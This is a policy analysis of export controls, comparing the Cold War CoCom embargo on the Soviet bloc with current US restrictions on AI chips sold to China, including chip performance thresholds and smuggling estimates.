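The United States entered 2026 with a large lead in orbital launches, mostly because of SpaceX. In 2025 the company launched its Falcon 9 rocket about 165 times, roughly half of all orbital launches in the world, while China as a whole made about 90. SpaceX's Starlink internet network had more than 9,000 working satellites by the end of that year. Hoffner counted about 2,200 working satellites worldwide in 2020. The United States does not lead in every area of space, though. In June 2024 China became the first country to bring back samples from the far side of the Moon.

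Falcon 9 is cheap to fly because its booster, the large first stage, lands and flies again. SpaceX first landed one after an orbital launch in December 2015. Two Chinese rockets, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit in December 2025 but lost their boosters while trying to land them. By then, SpaceX's lead over China in landing orbital boosters was therefore at least ten years.

Export controls helped SpaceX in one respect, by preventing Chinese rockets from launching any satellite with American parts. SpaceNews reported that a European-built satellite moved to Falcon 9 because the Chinese option was blocked. But American launch companies had the same protection in 2002–06, when their share of the international commercial market was 20%, half what it had been in the late 1990s. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributed that fall mainly to price, which reusable boosters later lowered.

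Controls may also have slowed Chinese imitation, since American law treats rocket technology as a munition and SpaceX cannot legally share it. But the example of Blue Origin, another American rocket company, suggests that the engineering was the bigger obstacle. Blue Origin could freely hire American rocket engineers and had funding from Amazon's billionaire founder, Jeff Bezos, yet it did not land an orbital booster until November 2025, almost ten years after SpaceX.

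## The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc

The satellite rules cost American companies sales partly because European companies could take the orders. During the Cold War, the United States had tried to avoid this problem by persuading its allies to withhold the same goods. From 1949 to 1994, they agreed on what to withhold through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom's record is the longest test of premise 2, that the leader and its allies control the inputs.

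### A committee without a treaty

In the early 1980s CoCom's members were Japan and fourteen NATO countries, including the United States and Canada. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. A related body, ChinCom, ran a stricter embargo on China in response to its part in the Korean War.

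CoCom was never based on a treaty. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it remained a "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Its decisions were not legally binding, and only the United States controlled what foreign buyers did with its goods after the first sale.

Members could also ask for an exception to sell a listed item, but they had to show that it no longer mattered militarily or that military use was unlikely. During the 1970s détente, a period of eased tensions between the superpowers, members received thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The machines probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of their missiles.

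Nixon was stricter about computers. In March 1974 he banned the export of the most powerful ones to communist countries because they were useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes, though he slightly raised the limit for ordinary machines. Weiss, who led the White House review behind the decision, describes it in *The Farewell Dossier*.

### Shopping, spying and dummy companies

Soviet officials acquired Western technology legally where they could. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a state committee set aside scarce foreign currency to buy uncontrolled technology for military purposes, and turned to the intelligence services when open methods failed. Before 1980 the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, the raw material for chips.

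The Soviets also used official visits to collect technology. Weiss writes that about a third of a 100-member Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and that a guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another delegation got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, it asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Pentagon no time to object.

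The Soviet Union relied heavily on Directorate T, the KGB's department for scientific espionage, for technology that it could not get openly. *Hard Then, Harder Now* dates the department to 1963, while Weiss dates it to a reorganisation in 1970. By the mid-1980s the department had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad.

Western governments learned the scale of the operation from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the stolen material. He volunteered to work for French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell, and photographed 4,000 documents. They named more than 200 of the directorate's officers in the West and listed what Moscow had obtained and still wanted. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981.

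The US Office of the Secretary of Defense described much of the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The Soviet Union had two programmes. One collected documents and single samples for weapons designers, with a budget of about half a billion roubles a year. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents it gathered each year were unclassified. The other programme bought factory equipment in bulk, often through Western traders who falsified licences, invented customers and set up dummy companies. One trader, the West German Richard Mueller, had more than 75 firms at one time. In 1983 he tried to send seven large American computers to the Soviet Union, but Sweden and West Germany seized much of the shipment on the way.

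Sources disagree about how often the collectors succeeded. The Office of the Secretary of Defense found that they met about a third of the weapons designers' requests each year, and took this as a sign that Western controls had some effect. Weiss puts the KGB's success rate at two-thirds to three-quarters. Both could be right if unmet requests stayed on the list. A request with a one-in-three chance each year would have about a 70% chance of being met within three years (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70). In that case, the controls often only delayed the Soviet Union.

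Vetrov's list of unfilled requests also gave the CIA a way to sabotage the programme. In January 1982, Weiss proposed that the agency supply what the KGB wanted, but with hidden faults. He writes that doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines into a gas pipeline. NATO countries also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, which he credits with ending most of the directorate's work in Europe. Weiss had a stake in the story, but his proposal shows that a leading country can make theft less useful without preventing it, because a country that knows some of the parts it steals are faulty has to test them all.

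### The propeller machines

In the most notorious breach of the embargo, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers, without routing them through a third country. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the Norwegian trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not control. The suppliers then kept updating the software at the Soviet site from 1982 to 1984.

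Toshiba had earlier refused to sell, but it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar machines in violation of the rules. The French government excused the sales by saying that the machines only slightly exceeded the permitted limits and that CoCom "did not work very well."

The French sales make it less certain that the embargo held the Soviet Union back until Toshiba and Kongsberg broke it. If the French machines were good enough to make the propellers, the embargo had already failed, and the two companies helped the Soviet Union less than it seemed.

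The cost to the United States is also uncertain. The machines sold for $17 million, and members of Congress put the damage at $30 billion. Merton points out in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that the $30 billion figure rested mainly on the claim that the US Navy would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

### Five estimates of the Soviet lag

| Estimate | Subject | Gap | Role of controls |
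|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, head of the Pentagon's export control effort, 1978 | Electronics | US lead of 2–5 years | They contributed |
| Philip Hanson, scholar of Soviet trade, 1981 | Soviet military capabilities | No figure | "Probably" an important constraint |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics | 10–12 years in the mid-1970s, 4–6 by 1985 | Soviet acquisitions cut the lead |
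| CIA, March 1985 | Civilian computer technology | From 3 years to more than 10 | No estimate; it listed Soviet failings |
| CIA, 1986 | The semiconductor industry | 8–9 years | "Possibly" a cause, but Soviet management mattered more |

*Hard Then, Harder Now* reports the first two estimates and Merton the last. They differ partly because they counted different things. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates on which each side first delivered equivalent products. By that measure the Soviet Union was four to six years behind in microprocessors, the same range the Pentagon gave for microelectronics as a whole. But a Soviet factory could deliver a new chip years before the industry could make it well and in quantity. The CIA analysts added that the American lead in computers would be at least several years longer if they could include quality and the number of units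 produced. That would bring it close to the eight or nine years the CIA gave for the whole semiconductor industry in 1986.

The Pentagon and CIA figures for 1985 may also not be independent. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent the Pentagon's paper to several contacts on the day of its release. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (Gates, 1985), he remarked that although the paper did not say who had prepared it, the recipients might find its "graphics and style familiar", apparently meaning that the CIA had written it.

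Mountain's figure is harder to reconcile with the rest. A US lead of 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s could hardly have shrunk to two to five years by 1978, unless Mountain defined "electronics" or "lead" differently.

The estimates also served different purposes. Mountain ran the controls he was assessing. When Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger released the 1985 paper, which called for stricter controls, he complained that the West was "subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union" (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Some of the paper's figures came from Soviet managers, who liked to exaggerate how much stolen technology had saved them, though the Pentagon thought these figures were conservative.

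None of the five estimates shows how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without an embargo. The Pentagon's figures give at best an upper limit on what better enforcement could have achieved. The microelectronics lead shrank by about six years while the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. A perfect embargo would have preserved all six years only if that equipment caused all of the narrowing. But some of the equipment was not subject to export controls, and the Soviet Union was also investing heavily in its own research and factories.

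The effect on weapons is also unclear. In one paper, the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that Soviet officials believed documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years in developing a radar. But it also concluded that stolen technology improved new Soviet weapons without much changing how long they took to field.

### Why so much technology helped so little

Many scholars think that the Soviet Union lagged mainly because it used foreign technology badly. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an early form of computer memory. The factory was rated to make 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity. The CIA's report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company itself stopped making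 plated-wire memory in 1976, so even a successful factory would have produced an outdated product.

The Soviet Union also failed to make full use of simpler imports. Xerox sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, but many of them stood unused. Merton cites a 1975 survey, taken years after the sale, which found that 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand.

Soviet managers had little reason to experiment, because trying new methods could make them miss their production quotas. Government bodies also competed for the same imports. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. The CIA's analysts also blamed excessive secrecy, because laboratories unaware of each other's work duplicated it.

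Low output made the problem worse. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American manufacturers said they quickly learned from large production runs which steps were ruining chips. Soviet factories had fewer chances to learn this, even when they had the same machines.

Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, conclude that restricting a country's imports does not change its rate of innovation if its economy can't use them to innovate. But the embargo may have caused some of the Soviet Union's difficulty using imported technology. The Soviets could steal a finished product more easily than they could get Western engineers to teach them a process, and the CIA expected that complete factories or detailed production know-how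 would narrow particular gaps, at least for a time. The Yerevan factory is evidence against this explanation, because the Soviet Union had extensive documentation and working equipment.

The argument also fits civilian industry better than weapons. A 1983 national intelligence estimate, excerpted in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, called the assimilation of Western technology a major factor in Soviet progress in microelectronics and computers. The CIA also thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, and that other users would face the shortages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*, the Pentagon judged that the Soviet Union matched or led the West in tanks, artillery and air defence, but that the United States was well ahead in data processing and stealth.

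A rival's difficulty in absorbing foreign technology matters least when it can use a product as it arrives, so the ban on powerful computers is one of the stronger cases for CoCom. An imported supercomputer would have needed skilled operators and programmers, but not a Soviet industry capable of building another. Weiss's review had concluded that Moscow would spend its limited foreign currency on the most powerful machines it could get. American customers could buy a supercomputer from 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985 at the earliest.

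### Would a better absorber be harder to hold back?

China has been far better than the Soviet Union at turning foreign technology into its own products. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites China's solar and battery industries, each with about 80% of world exports or supply, and infers that export controls will work less well against China than they did against the Soviet Union.

This inference combines two claims, that the lead will be shorter and that controls will add less to it. In the route model, the first can be true when the second is false. Suppose a country that absorbs technology badly needs 60 months to put a purchased technology to use and 72 months to develop it alone, and has no quicker way to get it. A ban on purchases adds only 12 months to the lead. If a more capable country needs 18 months after buying and 50 months alone, the same ban adds 32 months, even though the lead under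 the ban is 22 months shorter. But if the capable country could develop the technology alone in 24 months, the ban would add only 6.

How much controls slow China therefore depends on how quickly it can replace each item. In 2023, Levin and colleagues thought China still had some of the Soviet Union's organisational problems, and that these might protect the American lead better than export restrictions. China's later progress with fighter engines suggests they underestimated how well it can develop hard technologies, at least where the state has persisted for decades.

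China also has advantages over the Soviet Union in getting around an embargo. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than 10% of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can retaliate by withholding critical minerals, and the Soviet Union had nothing comparable to withhold. China also recruits engineers from leading foreign chip companies. The Soviet Union had few such recruits, though Weiss credits two former members of the Rosenberg spy network with setting up its modern microelectronics industry.

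### Did CoCom work?

*Hard Then, Harder Now* gives a largely pessimistic account, in which control lists grow, enforcement weakens and allies fall out. Lists grow partly because so much technology is dual-use. After the Bucy Report urged officials to control know-how, the Pentagon drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including software and sensors. Politicians also turn to export controls in a crisis. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, members of Congress asked why anyone had allowed the equipment to be sold. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that *The Economist* said anyone could buy "at a thousand different places". Officials feared that the Soviet Union could link many small computers to do the work of a large one.

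The worst quarrel among the allies came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. Washington imposed sanctions and extended them to foreign companies while European firms were helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts.

The link between longer lists and weaker enforcement is less certain. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow, which supports the argument. But enforcement weakened in the 1970s largely because governments, including the United States, wanted more trade with the Soviet Union. The many exceptions may mean that the list was too long, or that members no longer cared enough to enforce it. The later quarrel over the pipeline was about American sanctions that went beyond anything CoCom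 had agreed.

Galeev and Sastry conclude the opposite, that "for all intents and purposes, it worked." They think CoCom succeeded, to the extent that it did, because the leading industrial countries acted together. They add that it began before transistors transformed telecommunications, so it reinforced an early American advantage. But they also call its results mixed and describe poor enforcement, and they do not estimate how the Soviet Union would have fared without the embargo.

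For Merton, the strongest indirect evidence that the controls worked is how hard Moscow lobbied against them. Soviet officials clearly wanted the banned goods, but the Yerevan factory showed that a government can want a technology badly and then fail to use it. According to a former CIA economist whom Merton cites, the agency was "consistently bearish" about export controls, because other countries often did not join them and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

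Even the pessimists would keep some controls. Michael Mastanduno, who wrote *Hard Then, Harder Now* with Jennifer Lind, said in *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, that controls are worth the effort if the list of controlled goods stays short. He thought they make a "modest contribution" to staying ahead at best. The evidence supports that judgement better than it supports a verdict of decisive success or complete failure. CoCom probably delayed Soviet access to some goods that the bloc could not make, such as the largest computers, but Soviet mismanagement explains more of the overall gap.

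### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, and two years later a larger group of countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. It has a common control list for weapons and dual-use goods but no target country. Each member decides whether to approve its own sales, so the arrangement serves mainly as a forum for exchanging information. Russia is a member, but China is not. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used the shared information for intelligence.

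The machines that make the most advanced chips are on the Wassenaar list, but members are not obliged to keep them from China. The United States has instead negotiated with suppliers such as Japan and the Netherlands one at a time. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, whereas now Chinese companies have been able to stockpile equipment after Washington announced a restriction and before its partners followed.

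Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, and the analyst Emily Weinstein have proposed a new multilateral body, which they call "CoCom's daughter", to close such gaps. Lind and Mastanduno oppose the idea. They argue that a formal body would force countries that depend on trade with China to choose sides, and that some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join. The United States would then have to decide whether to impose sanctions on an ally.

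## AI chips: the export rules and the ways around them

The most advanced AI chips are the best case for premise 2, that the leader and its allies control the inputs, because only a few companies make them. CoCom's members, by contrast, argued over long lists of goods, many of which other countries could also make. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, and other American firms such as AMD and Google design most of the rest. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them on extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML makes. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply nearly all the high-speed memory the chips need. All of these companies are American or based in places that depend heavily on the United States for their defence.

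Chinese companies make AI chips too, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured by computing power. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

Control over the chips weakens once they leave the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some buyers deal with Nvidia directly, while others buy from server makers or from small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know the reseller plans to divert them, though they are not allowed to ignore warning signs.

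### How the rules measure a chip

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, sets performance limits instead of only banning chips by name. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying operations per second by the bit length largely cancels out this difference. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second or about 989 trillion 16-bit ones, and both give a TPP of about 15,830. If TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

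The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops designers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a large chip into several small ones, because each small chip has the same density as the large one.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Area | Performance density | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 3,350 GB/s |
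| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 4,800 GB/s |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | 4,000 GB/s |

Under BIS's October 2023 limits, a data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping somewhat weaker chips, and BIS could then demand a licence. This requirement started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

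The H100 and H200 have more than three times the total processing performance (TPP) at which a chip requires a licence. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below the lower band, with a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 and a performance density of 2.9 against a limit of 3.2.

### Rules and redesigned chips

Nvidia had also designed chips to fit under the first set of limits. In October 2022 BIS required licences for chips that combined a TPP of at least 4,800 with connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Slow connections handicap training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and connections of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, met both thresholds. About a month later Nvidia was offering China the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which followed later, was an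 H100 with slower connections. Both kept the full processing power of the originals.

A year after the first rule, BIS dropped connection speed from its test and added performance density. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop buyers from sending chips to China through third countries. Nvidia replaced the A800 and H800 with the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together they had the processing power of about 220,000 H100s.

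TPP understates what an H20 can do. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so its memory bandwidth (how fast it can read them) often limits how fast it can run the model. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing power but 19% more memory bandwidth, so it is fairly good for running a large model, though poor for training one.

In December 2024, BIS began requiring a licence for high-bandwidth memory, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). This memory consists of stacked memory chips placed right next to the processor. Earlier rules had dealt mainly with processors, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out. The new requirement made it harder for Chinese companies to build good AI chips of their own. But it covered only memory sold separately, so China could still buy the same kind of memory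 inside an H20.

The Biden administration's last attempt was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. Earlier rules were meant to identify bad buyers, but this one would have limited how many chips most countries could accumulate. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that exports to any country would have needed a licence, with an exemption for 18 allies and partners. Many other countries would have faced national caps. Each buyer could have ordered up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

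The rule also covered some model weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nobody therefore knows whether national caps would have reduced smuggling.

Each of Nvidia's redesigned chips was legal, and each was worse than the one China would otherwise have bought. The rules did reduce what China could buy legally, but more slowly than BIS intended, because BIS took a year to restrict the A800 and about 18 months to restrict the H20.

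### Chips for minerals

In 2025 the chip rules became part of a trade dispute. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and guided missiles. In April it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for several of them. The same month, the Commerce Department required licences for the H20, which stopped its sale. In July the administration reversed the decision. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over magnets and argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

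That argument depended on China allowing the H20 in, but China restricted imports of the chip soon afterwards. Because Beijing's own policy was then keeping the H20 out, Chinese companies' lack of it after the summer of 2025 is not evidence that American controls worked.

A second exchange began in September, when BIS brought in its 50% ownership rule for the Entity List. On 9 October China announced worldwide controls on rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, both governments suspended these measures. The US suspension was for one year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It had controlled some of these minerals since 2023, and in December 2024, the day after BIS announced its memory rule, it had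 banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

Premise 5, that denial harms the leader less than the rival, is harder to defend when the United States depends on China for inputs to its weapons, because strict chip controls can then endanger that supply as well as reduce sales. A government may reasonably give up a control to secure a supply of magnets. But a control that is open to negotiation protects the lead less reliably, because the government may drop it for unrelated reasons.

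The truce also affected enforcement. The United States has held off adding the AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT to the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far better chip than the H20. The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Compute Law Blog (2026). The H200 is within both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds them, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

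The rule in the Federal Register limits licensed shipments of a chip to China to half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. It also requires the buyer to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The chips must also pass through the United States for laboratory testing. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that they incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country.

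Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the change cut the gap between the best controlled chip and the best uncontrolled one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The gap shrank by a factor of 6.7, which is also the ratio of the H200's processing power to the H20's. The H200 is not entirely uncontrolled, since every sale still needs a licence.

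The policy resembles the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022, under which the leading country sells older chips once it has better ones. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that the controls had loosened on paper but that the effect on legal shipments to China was uncertain.

### How many chips smugglers bring in

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and roughly what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the time. Epoch's figures imply that China had another 1.2 million or so H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so across the 90% range, the smuggled share would be about 20% to 57%.

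Epoch reached its estimate in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. Epoch listed twelve such cases, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

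Two unproven cases account for nearly 90% of the listed total. In one, prosecutors accuse people connected with the American server maker Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth arrived there. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that appears to have imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres. In its model, Epoch allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

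The detection rate is even less certain. Epoch assumes the known cases are about 25% of the total, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It based this estimate partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is no direct way to check whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

Epoch's second method estimates smuggling from the number of black-market sellers in China, where selling the chips is legal. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and gets a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents. But it assumes that each seller sells anywhere from 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and fewer reports give seller counts for 2025, when most of the smuggling took place.

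The two medians are close, but with ranges this wide that could easily be chance. Epoch combined the methods by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the range. This is justified if the methods' errors are unrelated. If they share some errors, for instance because both rely on what the same few newspapers discovered, the true range is wider than the published one.

Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk are not independent checks. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents starts from the Center's estimate for 2024, and Epoch borrowed much of its second method from the same source. Documents support only a small part of any of these totals. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes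 bought 56 restricted chips in about half a year. Institutions with ties to the government and the defence industry made most of these purchases.

The black-market price is better evidence that the controls have some effect. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as Chinese companies wanted, competition would push the price down towards the manufacturer's. The controls therefore seem to work partly by making chips more expensive, but a rich AI company or a military laboratory can afford the higher price.

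The H20 ban suggests that blocking legal chip sales increases smuggling. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, while the ban was in force. Epoch converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or around 15,000 a month, which is about what legal H20 imports had averaged over the previous year or so. Some of the smuggling would have happened anyway, and more than half of it consisted of B200s, which China could not have bought legally. Still, the ban reduced China's chip supply by less than the loss of H20 sales would suggest.

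### Servers through Malaysia

Researchers can use customs records to measure smuggling without relying on informants. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese importers have less reason to hide the goods than Malaysian exporters do, because China doesn't enforce American rules. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

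Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Two countries may classify the same machine differently, or one may record where it was made and the other where it was shipped from. The gap is consistent with smuggling on the scale Epoch estimates but does not prove it. Malaysia's own imports are even harder to interpret. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports $6.45 billion of graphics chips in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Smuggling could explain some of the rise, but Malaysia was also building many large data centres.

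On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 AI servers, worth about $12 million, declared as electric components. They had seized 72 servers there in June, and they blame the same syndicate for five smuggling attempts in all, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

In another case, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte sold a Malaysian customer a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had every permit it needed and a signed promise that the buyer would not resell the rack to a forbidden destination. The Bucy Report had expressed little confidence in such promises in 1976. The rack later turned up in a data centre in Shanghai, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*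 (2026).

Malaysia has required permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips since 2025, but The Rakyat Post reports that the Malaysian government admits it has no specific law to stop re-exports of the chips themselves. Malaysia's position matters more to premise 2 than Taiwan's or the Netherlands' because the controls depend on Malaysian customs officers even though the country makes none of the critical inputs.

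### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use chips that never enter China. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described by Fortune (2025). Most customers can send their data over the internet instead of travelling. US Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained models in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

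Rented computing power is harder to count than smuggled chips, because data centres keep their customer lists private and the same chip can serve Chinese and other customers at different times. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes it, so any rented capacity is in addition to the 660,000.

Megaspeed, a company founded in 2023, rented computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, and Nvidia had found about 86,000 of them at its sites. If those 86,000 had the same mix of models as Epoch assumes for the missing chips, they had the computing power of about 190,000 H100s, or a tenth of all the AI computing power inside China. That is an upper limit on what they supplied to Chinese customers, since Megaspeed may have had other customers too.

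American officials took a long time to act against Megaspeed. They opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police the next month, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, its first additions to the list in 13 months.

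The Korea Times reports that news had broken two weeks earlier of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless, and Megaspeed says it obeys the export rules. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

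The government's answer to renting was the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026. It sets the limit for serving Chinese companies without a licence at 12 million TPP per data centre. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758,

which matches the figure of about 750 H100s in The Vanguard USA (2026). Three racks like the one found in Shanghai would reach the limit.

A cluster of 750 H100s is very small for training a leading model. Running at 40% of their rated speed for three months, the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a ninth of the number that outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. They are still useful for running a finished model or for small experiments.

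A customer could rent 750 chips in each of several places, so the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work. Centres that are not linked count separately. Splitting a training run between them would be slow, but a company that only wanted to answer its users' questions could easily spread the work across them.

There is also an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same chips can train a chatbot, so an inspector would have to know both who the customer is and what they are running.

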